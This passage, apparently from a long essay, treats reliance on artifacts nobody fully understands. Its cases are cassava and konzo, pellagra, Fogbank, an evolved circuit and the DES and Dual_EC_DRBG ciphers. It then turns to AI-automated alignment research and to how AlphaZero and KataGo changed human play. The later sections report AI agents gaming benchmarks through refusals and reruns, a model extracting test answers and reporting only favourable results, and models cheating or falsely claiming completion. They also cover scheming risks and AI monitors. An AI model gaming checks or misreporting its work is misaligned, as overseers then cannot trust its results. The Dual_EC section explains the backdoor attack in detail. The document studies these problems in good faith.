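In Kahemba, a badly affected district of the DRC, the recommended method is to soak cassava roots for three or four nights, dry them in the sun and pound them into flour. *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment* (Kashala-Abotnes, Sombo and colleagues, 2018) reports that soaking for more than 72 hours removes 90% of the poison, but that people take shortcuts during droughts or when traders are buying heavily. In the villages that Banea and colleagues studied, women generally soaked the roots for two days. Chisté and colleagues found in Brazil that roots held more than three times as much cyanide after two days of soaking as after four.

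The amount of cyanide left in cassava flour depends on more than soaking time. In Kahemba, 88 of 112 households reported soaking their cassava for at least three nights, yet the flour averaged 52 mg/kg of cyanide, about five times the international limit. Some households may have overstated the time, or three nights may not have been enough for their roots.

During a drought, hungry families have less time to wait and less other food, and cassava plants make two to four times as much linamarin. A woman who followed her usual recipe exactly could therefore serve dangerous flour. War also leads people to shorten the processing, and thieves may take the finished flour. In the villages in the DRC, farmers grew almost nothing but bitter cassava because people often stole the sweet kind. The recipe was safe only in years of normal rain and for people who also ate some protein, but nobody had needed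 to state these conditions while both were met.

### Protecting people from a disease they rarely see

A simple wetting method removes more of the cyanide. A cook puts her flour in a bowl and marks its level with a knife. She stirs in water, which at first makes the flour sink, until the mixture rises back to the mark. Then she spreads it in a layer at most a centimetre thick and leaves it for two hours in the sun or five in the shade. The remaining linamarin breaks down, the cyanide escapes as gas, and she makes porridge as usual.

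Banea and colleagues taught this "wetting method" in their six villages, where 144 of the 4,588 inhabitants had konzo and 29 cases had begun in 2013. After nine months, 68–94% of families were using it regularly. Average cyanide in the flour had fallen from 19–41 mg/kg, depending on the village, to 8–12, and nobody had developed konzo since the training. The project cost about $16 per person. It had no comparison villages, but the fall in cyanide makes it likely that the method did much to prevent new cases.

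In *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages*, Nhassico, Bradbury and colleagues (2015) tried the same thing in Mozambique. They found 77 people with konzo, but only five had developed it since the last drought, in 2005. In two of the villages, 30–40% of households took up the method, and fewer did in the third, Cava. Nhassico and colleagues conclude that the women had little incentive to use it because they saw few new cases.

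This is plausible, but the villages also differed in other ways. In the DRC, committees of women checked that each household used the method every day, and the project team visited monthly. The team in Mozambique came less often. Of the three Mozambican villages, Cava had the most konzo, including an epidemic in 2005, but the lowest uptake, perhaps because the team trained fewer women there. The DRC villages fit the explanation better. Uptake was 68% in Mutombo, where konzo was least common, and 88% in Kinkamba, where it was most common.

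If people keep a safeguard only while they can see the harm it prevents, they will abandon one that works. That had not happened in Kay Kalenge, the first village in the DRC to learn the wetting method. Women there were still using it five years later, although it had apparently stopped new cases. It had also spread by word of mouth to three neighbouring villages. Wetting makes the porridge less bitter, so the women may have kept it partly for the taste, as Mercier and Morin suggest the Tukanoans do with their rested mash. But better taste evidently did not persuade most households in the Mozambican villages.

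Badly processed cassava may do more harm by impairing children's thinking than by causing konzo. Chen and Wu estimate that each milligram of cyanide per kilogram of flour lowers young children's scores on a test similar to an IQ test by 0.19 points. Typical flour in the DRC, at 12.5 mg/kg, would lower their scores by about 2.4 points. The estimate rests on Kashala-Abotnes and colleagues' study of 114 children, who were tested only once, so it may partly reflect other disadvantages in their lives. If it is right, parents have almost no chance of noticing the damage.

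A family could, however, use a simple test kit to compare the cyanide in its flour before and after wetting, without waiting for the next drought. Both trials used kits whose colour, from yellow to brown, shows how much cyanide is in flour or how much thiocyanate is in urine. The trials used the kits to evaluate the method and did not test whether families who saw their own results were more likely to keep using it.

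### Maize without lime

Cooks in Mexico and Central America have boiled maize with lime or wood ash for about 3,000 years. The alkali loosens the tough skins and helps the ground maize form a dough that holds together. It also releases niacin, a vitamin that maize contains in a form people can barely absorb. After 1492 Spanish ships carried maize to Europe, but Europeans did not adopt the lime treatment. They ground the dry kernels in mills and ate the meal mostly as porridge, which doesn't have to hold together.

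Poor families who ate little but maize developed pellagra, which causes rashes on skin exposed to the sun, diarrhoea, confusion and often death. The Spanish doctor Gaspar Casal described it in 1735. It later became common in northern Italy and, in the early 20th century, in the American South, where it killed perhaps 100,000 people. Doctors blamed spoiled maize or an infection. From 1914 Joseph Goldberger of the US Public Health Service showed that a better diet prevented it, and in 1937 Conrad Elvehjem found that niacin cured a similar disease in dogs.

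Europeans had left behind the beans that Mexicans traditionally ate with maize, as well as the lime. Beans also protected against pellagra, because they supply tryptophan, an amino acid that maize lacks and that the body can turn into niacin. Europeans who could afford meat and milk with their maize did not get pellagra either. As with konzo, the danger became apparent only when people ate a poor diet.

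Asking for an explanation might have made the mistake more likely. A cook in Mexico could have correctly told a European visitor that lime softens the skins and makes better dough. The visitor could reasonably have concluded that people who had a mill and liked porridge didn't need lime. A step can have an unknown purpose as well as a known one, and people who understand the known one may feel free to drop the step. Anyone who requires an explanation before a change should therefore ask whether the known purpose is the only one.

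### The impurity in Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. A plant in Tennessee made it until 1989 and then closed. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, decided to make more of it for the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had left.

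The agency rebuilt the process from historical records and constructed a new plant. In March 2007 it discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the agency finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million for solving the production problems, $23 million for developing a substitute and $24 million for keeping an assembly plant ready during the delay.

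TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises the explanation that Los Alamos National Laboratory published in 2009. The new process made Fogbank too pure for the warheads, because a later stage of production depended on an impurity that the original purification had never fully removed. Nobody had measured or controlled this impurity because nobody knew it mattered. Once the engineers found this out, they worked out how much was needed and added it deliberately.

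GAO and the NNSA disagree about whether the NNSA had lost the knowledge to make Fogbank. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denies forgetting the recipe and says it lost only experienced staff and a working plant. Even with every written instruction, it could still have been unable to make usable Fogbank. People write down what they think matters, so fuller instructions would probably have left out the impurity too. Samples of the old material and its ingredients would have been more useful, because engineers could have compared them with the new batches.

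The Navy had strongly preferred Fogbank to a cheaper substitute because of its record in nuclear tests. But those tests had used the impure material, and the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, so the purer version had no such record.

GAO blames the delay mainly on poor management. The weapons agency had planned to rehearse the process in a small pilot plant while it built the new one, but it diverted some of the money to other weapons. More trial batches would probably have revealed the problem sooner, provided they used the new purification method.

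### A circuit that suited one chip

The clearest example is a circuit that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex produced by artificial evolution in 1996. The circuit, described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. It had no clock to time the tones with. A signal crosses one cell of such a chip in a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone takes a thousandth of a second.

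The team that evolved NASA's antenna scored its designs in a simulator. Thompson loaded each of his designs onto a real chip, whose cells and connections he could rearrange by computer, and measured how well it worked. After thousands of rounds of selection, a circuit in a square of 100 cells separated the tones. Engineers normally use these cells as simple on-off switches. But Thompson scored the circuits only on their output, so selection could favour one that relied on physical quirks of the silicon that an engineer would try to avoid.

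Thompson fixed cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Many made no difference, but Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) notes that some parts that looked unnecessary proved essential. These cells had no connected path to the rest of the working circuit, so they must have influenced it in some other way, perhaps through the power supply. Simplifying the design by deleting every unconnected cell would have damaged it.

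The circuit also worked less well on a different part of the same chip until Thompson evolved it further. It was reliable only over a range of about 10°C, roughly the range the chip had been through during the experiment. Thompson had never specified a location or a temperature, but every test had taken place at a particular location on the chip and a particular temperature.

He and Paul Layzell later tested each candidate on several chips at different temperatures, and evolved a circuit that worked on all the chips. They had to vary the conditions they wanted the circuit to tolerate, but they didn't need to know how it worked.

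### Conditions that never changed

Thompson's circuit shows why a good record can be misleading. Suppose one artifact works only below 30°C and another works at any temperature. If every test is at 20°C, both will pass every time, and the 3/n rule will give them the same tiny failure rate. People can learn whether a condition matters only if it varies, and the conditions nobody has listed are often ones that have never changed.

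All four artifacts had worked well under a particular set of conditions, and then somebody or something changed one that nobody had recorded. Different precautions would have helped in each case:

| Case | What had mattered unnoticed | Useful record | What to monitor | Limit on changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cassava | Protein in the diet, normal rain | Soaking time, and what people eat with cassava | Cyanide in flour and thiocyanate in urine, especially in a drought | No shorter soaking unless the flour tests as safe |
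| Maize | Niacin released by lime, protein from beans | The whole method and the foods that go with it | The health of people who eat little else | Keep the lime, or eat maize only as part of a mixed diet |
| Fogbank | An impurity | Samples and analyses of the old material | How each new batch differs from those samples | Try each change to the process in the pilot plant first |
| Thompson's circuit | One part of one chip, a narrow range of temperatures | The chip, position and temperatures used in the tests | Accuracy as the temperature changes | No moving or trimming without new tests |

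Keeping records is the easiest of these precautions, but people can't describe what they don't notice, which is a reason to keep samples, complete logs and working copies of the old version as well as instructions. Monitoring can catch a problem whose cause nobody knows, as long as someone measures the right thing early enough. Before anybody knew about niacin, doctors could have compared how often people got sick when they lived on maize and when they ate a mixed diet.

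Limits on changing a practice work only for changes that people choose. No rule about soaking cassava could have stopped a drought from making the roots more poisonous. People who use an opaque artifact therefore have to monitor both the artifact and its surroundings. Staged release in a new place also helps, but a first stage in a rainy year would have revealed little about the risk of konzo.

These four cases are famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how often such changes cause harm. People have moved and simplified many other practices without harm, and some changes are unavoidable. Modern safety rules, for example, kept the NNSA from rebuilding the old Fogbank plant as it was. Adding a step is often safer than removing one, and the wetting method did this by leaving the existing soaking and drying unchanged. But a change that looks like a harmless improvement can still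 do harm, as better purification did with Fogbank.

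## Does it matter how the artifact was produced?

Anyone can expand the 48-multiplication method and compare the result with the definition, so it doesn't matter who found it. Few artifacts allow such a complete check, and for the rest, users have to decide how heavily to weigh what they know about the maker. Two cases in cryptography looked alike to users but turned out very differently. In both, a US government standard contained numbers that nobody had publicly explained, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes, had helped design the standard.

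### Two sets of unexplained numbers

IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher, around 1974, after a bank asked for a way to protect messages sent by cash machines. DES scrambles 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds, using a secret 56-bit key. In each round, eight tables called S-boxes each replace six bits with four. IBM published the tables but not its reasons for choosing them, and many people suspected a hidden weakness. Before the US government adopted DES in 1977, its standards bureau, NBS, held a workshop where 42 people from government, industry and universities analysed the cipher's mathematics and discussed possible weaknesses.

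The reasons stayed secret until Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that he and his colleagues had designed the tables to resist an attack then unknown to the public, *differential cryptanalysis*. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages, a and b, that differ in chosen bits. Before each table, the machine combines the message with part of the key k by the operation ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The key then drops out of the comparison:

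(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

The attacker therefore knows how the two inputs to the first tables differ, even without the key. If a certain input difference often produces the same output difference, he can guess how the difference will travel through later rounds. When a pair comes out with the difference he predicted, he can work out some of the key.

IBM required that, for any input difference, at most eight of the 32 possible pairs of inputs to a table could give the same output difference. Each table the difference passes through therefore cuts the chance of a correct guess to a quarter or less. Other rules made the difference spread to more tables. The attacker's best remaining pattern succeeds about once in 234 tries for every two rounds, and it must hold for 12 rounds, so the attack needs about 234⁶, or 160 trillion, messages encrypted on the target machine.

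The attack became public around 1990. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir used it to break an eight-round version of DES in minutes on a PC, but the full cipher held up well. De Meyer and Vaudenay note in *DES S-box Generator* that other tables, or even the same tables in a different order, would have made DES much easier to attack. According to Coppersmith, IBM kept quiet about the attack after talks with the NSA because it worked against many other ciphers. But the designers had not planned for linear cryptanalysis, a later attack that needed less text. A stricter rule for the tables would have made that attack harder.

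Dual_EC_DRBG, which the US standards agency NIST approved in 2006, generates random numbers for uses such as secret keys. It relies on two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding a point to itself s times is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work out s from the result. The generator keeps a secret number s and does two things at each step:

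- It outputs the x-coordinate of sQ, without the first 16 bits.
- It replaces s with the x-coordinate of sP.

Suppose an attacker knows a number d for which P = dQ. He sees one output, tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and so recovers the point sQ. Then he multiplies it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number, so anyone who computes it can predict all the generator's later output. This is useful to a spy because programs send some random numbers openly and turn others into keys.

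Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, described the attack in 2007 in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They replaced Q with a point for which they knew the secret number, and in every experiment 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes a similar test on commercial software. With substituted points, the attack on one version of RSA Security's library took about two seconds on a small computing cluster.

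Such a d exists for every choice of Q. A designer who started from a secret number would know it, but one who picked Q at random would not. Bernstein and colleagues point out that an honest designer could even have started from a secret number and then destroyed it. Two identical copies of the generator could therefore differ in safety, depending on whether someone had kept the secret number.

Ordinary testing could not have shown which copy a user had. Cryptographers found that the output was slightly biased, and Bruce Schneier's 2007 essay, *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, called this a cause for concern. But an honestly chosen Q would also have produced the bias. The official tests made matters worse by requiring the supplied P and Q, so a user who generated her own safe points could not get her product certified.

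Other evidence came from people and documents. In 2004 a NIST cryptographer asked where Q came from. A colleague on the project answered that it was essentially the public half of a key pair, and that the NSA had forbidden him to discuss a safer way to choose it. In 2013 newspapers reported that leaked NSA memos appeared to confirm a deliberate back door, though nobody has published d.

The agency's reputation would have misled people about both standards. People who distrusted its role in DES were suspicious of tables that made the cipher stronger, while anyone who learned from DES to trust its unexplained numbers would have been wrong about Dual_EC_DRBG. The important difference is that outsiders who knew about differential cryptanalysis could measure the strength of the DES tables, but they could not work out from Q whether someone had kept d.

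### When passing the test is the goal

An artifact can also contain faults that nobody planted and that its tests miss. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 candidate solutions to a problem, only one of which is right, and a test wrongly accepts 1% of the others. About 11 candidates will pass, and about ten of those will be wrong. The same test would be adequate for a maker who tried once and usually succeeded.

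If developers train a system by rewarding it for passing a test, it learns to produce more of whatever passes, including work with faults that the test can't detect. Developers can correct the faults that the test does detect, so a growing share of the remaining faults are ones the test misses.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner at Anthropic documented this in August 2026 in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents write programs that retrain small language models to behave better. In one experiment, the programs were meant to make the models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. Each team of eight agents tried to raise the score on a single benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for grading the answers.

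A model can score well on such a benchmark by refusing almost everything. Chen and colleagues expected this, so they also measured how often the retrained model answered harmless requests, and rejected programs that made it refuse too many of them. On the benchmark HarmBench, the rejected programs closed 80% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 29% for the accepted programs. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95% and 43%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

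The accepted programs had a less obvious problem. Each team's winner did well on the benchmark it was scored on, but made almost no difference on average across three related measures that weren't used for scoring. The check on harmless requests worked because the researchers knew that refusing is an easy way to look safe, but they could not have written a check for a shortcut that hadn't occurred to them.

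### Misleading research without bad intent

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and AI companies hope that AI agents will take over much of this work. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this could lead to convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps people judge whether the next is *scheming*, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The developers release the new generation if the estimated probability of scheming is low enough.

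Some of this work is easy to check, such as whether a program runs, but some depends on human judgement, which may be systematically wrong. Researchers can't safely test a powerful system by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and decide how much these reveal about what it would do. Then they have to combine many uncertain results into one estimate.

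Human researchers also get such judgements wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory forced them to give it up. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons to expect mistakes in AI-made research to be harder to catch than those in human research:

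- Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.
- Some arguments may rely on ideas that people can't follow.
- Agents that share training data and internal parameters are likely to make the same mistakes, so their studies support each other less than they seem to.

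The fourth reason matters even if every study is sound by its own standards. Suppose ten studies find a system safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they would all be wrong if it were false, the chance is at least 5%. A reader who overlooked the shared assumption would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 500,000.

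Bowkis and colleagues have only indirect evidence that this will happen. They cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. Honest work could not have passed these tests, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary research, and they concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They do not measure whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research.

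Still, the argument about training seems strong, because the jailbreak experiment shows the same effect with a benchmark instead of a human reviewer. The argument about shared mistakes is also plausible, because copies of one model are much more alike than the separately written programs that worried Littlewood and Strigini.

### Letting a benchmark decide

Chen and colleagues reply that the danger is greatest where people have to judge the work, so they chose problems where "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". They studied ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method and write a program that used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on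 three to five benchmarks whose questions the agents never saw.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. A method that achieved 80% on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. Using the geometric mean therefore made it hard to win by exploiting one badly designed benchmark.

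The researchers then tested the best methods on a benchmark hidden from the agents. For all ten kinds of behaviour, the leading method beat the untrained model. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and nearly always did better under Petri, a tool in which one AI model makes up conversations to provoke bad behaviour in another.

The agents also outperformed experienced people. Twenty-eight safety researchers worked on seven of the ten problems, spending up to eight hours on each idea, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' methods averaged 20%. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison.

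The hidden benchmark is good evidence that the methods did more than exploit particular questions. But "objective" is a little too strong, because language models grade some of the benchmarks, and a Claude model both conducts and grades the Petri conversations. Copies of Opus 4.8 also reviewed programs written by other copies of Opus 4.8, so author and reviewer could easily have missed the same mistake.

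The check for side effects was also weak. It rejected a method only if the trained model did clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Scores for following instructions generally had to fall by more than about 11 to 13 points for the check to reject a method. They fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these falls could easily be noise, but together they look like a real decline that stayed just within the check's limit.

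Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to judge, so they disagree with Bowkis and colleagues less than it first appears. Bowkis and colleagues were worried about the judgement of whether a powerful system is safe enough to release, and somebody still has to make that judgement after a benchmark shows a higher score.

### Does anyone know why the winning fix worked?

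In their most ambitious experiment, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet could create training data but not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data sets, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. After Anthropic's full alignment training, the released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

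The researchers describe what went into the winning data set and how it scored, but not why so few examples had such a large effect. At one example a minute, a person could read the whole set in a working week and still not know which examples mattered. This time Sonnet was also optimizing for the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent test. A different kind of audit would show whether the model had improved in general or had mainly got better at Petri's conversations.

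The researchers know more about the winning method for sycophancy because they reran the search with some of the agents' options removed. When agents could only train the model to imitate chosen answers, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap, or 6% with public data alone. When they could also train it to match the word probabilities of a "teacher" version of itself, the best method closed 18.7%. Without restrictions, the best method closed 26.4%. It made a better teacher by pushing the model's internal activity away from a pattern linked to sycophancy.

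This is a partial working rationale, though it comes from single runs on one small model. A user can infer from it that the teacher is the part to keep, much as mathematicians used the symmetries of the 48-multiplication method to work out how to repair it. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the same approach would still work after a lot of further training.

The agents also had to write a short paper on each method before they saw any results, and a monitor rejected papers that didn't match the code. This gives people an accurate description of what each program does. An agent's reasons for expecting a method to work are still a hypothesis, even when the method works.

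### Judging the work and judging the worker

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes *output-focused* evaluation of research, which examines the work itself, from *process-focused* evaluation, which examines how the work was produced. For example, a reader can judge a string theory textbook by following the physics, or by considering the authors' reputation and whether other physicists reviewed it.

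Most real judgements mix the two. In one of his examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts Bob could invent anything so elaborate. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager's checks might catch her employee's honest mistakes but miss bugs he hid on purpose, so she also needs some reason to think he isn't hiding any.

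The Anthropic experiments tested the output with the hidden benchmark and examined the process with AI monitors, which read the records of the agents' work, including their reasoning. The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, an agent had run the same method again in the hope of a luckier score. No one could have detected this from the score alone, because a lucky result looks just like a real improvement. Chen and colleagues detected no cheating in the methods they reported as winners.

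The monitors depend on agents leaving evidence in their records. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of the cheating, because such attempts still tend to show up in Opus 4.8's reasoning. It warns that this may not be true of future models. Anthropic had also recently learned that Claude could cheat by extracting test answers from a remote service and reporting only favourable results.

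Carlsmith thinks the process that produced an output matters more when the output is harder to judge. One way to study this process is to train a system on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on problems they can't check. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can directly confirm that its good performance carries over to those problems, because people can't evaluate the work. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and hopes to use that research to develop better ways of checking the rest.

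### When the maker stops mattering

A user can ignore who made a certified artifact if the specification covers everything she cares about, the checking program and definitions are trustworthy, and the certificate applies to the exact version she will use. Its safety also must not depend on a fact outside the artifact, such as who knows a secret. The Riemann proof meets these conditions for anyone who wants to know whether the hypothesis is true, even if its author is a known fraud.

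Dual_EC_DRBG fails the condition about outside facts. Even a flawless proof that a program followed the standard exactly would not rule out the back door, because the back door is in the standard. A mathematical argument was part of the generator's appeal, since a 2004 presentation claimed that "increased assurance" justified its slowness. But a proof could at best show that the generator's output is hard to predict for somebody who does not know d.

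NIST could have dealt with this in two ways. It could have derived Q from public data by a published calculation that gave nobody a practical way to learn d. Anyone could then have repeated the calculation to check that part of the process without trusting the designer. Alternatively, NIST could have changed the generator to discard about half the bits of each output instead of 16, as Shumow and Ferguson suggested. In the 256-bit version, even an attacker who knew d would then have had to try 2¹²⁸ possibilities, which is infeasible, instead of 65,536.

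The maker also matters when it writes the specification. If one AI system writes a program, the statement of what the program should do, and the proof that the program meets that statement, the same misunderstanding can affect all three. Someone else then has to review the statement or write it independently, as mathematicians did for the Riemann hypothesis.

Safety research has no adequate specification yet, because nobody has a formal definition of "not scheming" that a program could check. A certificate could at most confirm facts such as the score a model received on a benchmark. People who rely on AI-made safety research therefore have reason to ask which models produced it, what those models were rewarded for and who reviewed it. They would also learn more from a test by a different team with a different model than from ten more studies by the same agents.

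## Can understanding be recovered after adoption?

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody could explain how it worked until 1971, when the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, chemicals that contribute to pain, fever and swelling. If explanations always turned up eventually, adopting an artifact before anyone understood it would leave only a temporary gap in understanding. But if they often don't, people will come to depend on more and more things that nobody can explain.

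### What the explanation of aspirin was good for

People already knew that aspirin relieves headaches. Vane's discovery that it blocks the production of prostaglandins was useful because it connected this effect with others. Prostaglandins contribute to pain, but they also protect the stomach lining, which is why aspirin can cause ulcers. The enzyme that aspirin blocks also helps to make a substance that causes platelets to clump together, so people who take aspirin bleed more easily.

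By 1975 researchers had found that aspirin disables the enzyme permanently. Most cells soon make more of it, but platelets can't, and they live for about ten days. A small daily dose, too weak to do much for pain, should therefore be enough to reduce clotting and perhaps prevent heart attacks.

Lawrence Craven, a family doctor in California, had guessed this in the 1940s, after noticing that patients who chewed aspirin gum bled heavily. He gave aspirin to thousands of men, but he had no control group and few doctors took notice. The explanation gave researchers a better reason to run proper trials. In 1988 a trial of more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks found that a month of aspirin cut deaths from heart and circulatory disease by about 23%.

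The explanation also helped companies design new drugs, with mixed results. In the early 1990s researchers found that the enzyme has two main forms, one that protects the stomach and another that drives inflammation. Rofecoxib (Vioxx) blocked only the second form and caused fewer ulcers than older painkillers. The original explanation was true, but it left out that this form also helps to prevent clots. Researchers recognized this and warned of the danger in 1999, before the large trials revealed it. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

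### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

AI systems may make this kind of recovery faster, because researchers can study the system that produced a result as well as the result. The strongest evidence comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas from the program that people did not already have.

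When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many sequences of moves and prefers one. At each step, the activity in a layer of its neural network is a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues compared the preferred sequence (z⁺) with worse ones (z⁻) and looked for a list of weights, v, for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. They kept the weights as small and as few as possible, so that v would pick out a single idea. Each v was a candidate concept, something more present in the plans AlphaZero prefers than in those it rejects. (For ideas that AlphaZero avoids, they reversed the inequality.)

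They then discarded most of the candidates. To find teachable concepts, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. To find new ones, they kept only those they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

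Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
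| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it somewhere else, to tempt Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, and a queen sacrifice a few moves later works only because of that weakness. A player who simplified the plan by skipping the seemingly wasteful detour would lose.

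The results are encouraging, but the study tested only four people and had no comparison group that studied unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The earlier version of their paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed its move in a later puzzle on the same concept, giving up material for space.

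Nobody wrote the concepts down either. The method produces example positions but no explanation, and Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the examples of a concept have in common. The grandmasters seem to have gained some skill, but they might not have been able to explain what they had learned to anyone else.

### Better moves in Go

Evidence from Go covers many more people. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, covering only the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo, a superhuman program, estimated the chance of winning after the player's move and after its own choice. A move's quality was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's gave 52%, the player's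 move scored 97.

The quality of Go players' moves had barely changed in 66 years. After the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available, quality rose by 0.60 points for ordinary moves and by 1.11 points for novel moves, those that first took a game into a sequence nobody had recorded before. Novel moves had been 0.61 points worse than ordinary ones, and this gap shrank to 0.09.

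A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. If the gains of 0.60 percentage points per move add up, players now give away about 18 percentage points less in the opening than they used to.

They could have achieved this by memorising the program's moves, so Shin and colleagues looked at cases where memorisation would not help. Move quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and among replies to opponents who had just deviated from the program's moves. It also rose after move 20, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence never seen before.

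Since this compares two periods, something else could have contributed, but the programs are the most likely cause of a sudden rise after 66 flat years. The players seem to have learned something general. That is closer to understanding than the result of the wheel experiment, where people improved one device and still couldn't predict how others would behave. But Go players can use a program to analyze any position in seconds, while a factory that adopts an AI-designed process may have no program to consult about it.

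### Digesting a proof

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, uses the word "digestion" for the work of turning a correct proof into shared understanding. He argues that solving a problem involves five stages. Someone has to find a proof, verify it and explain it clearly. Other mathematicians then have to absorb it into their own work, and finally the field has to include the result in its standard theory, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". AI has sped up finding and verifying proofs far more than the other three stages.

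Tao thinks that even good writing can make a proof harder to understand. Human authors usually leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which show readers where to slow down. An AI system can make the hard steps read as smoothly as the easy ones. He proposes that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He considers a proof incomplete if no human can explain it, even when a computer has verified it.

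By that standard the Riemann proof is incomplete, though mathematicians have made rapid progress with it. Landymore reports that Alpöge guessed most of it was unnecessary, and he was apparently right. McBurnett (2026) says in *After the heroes* that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, soon rewrote the proof's 17 million lines in about 300,000.

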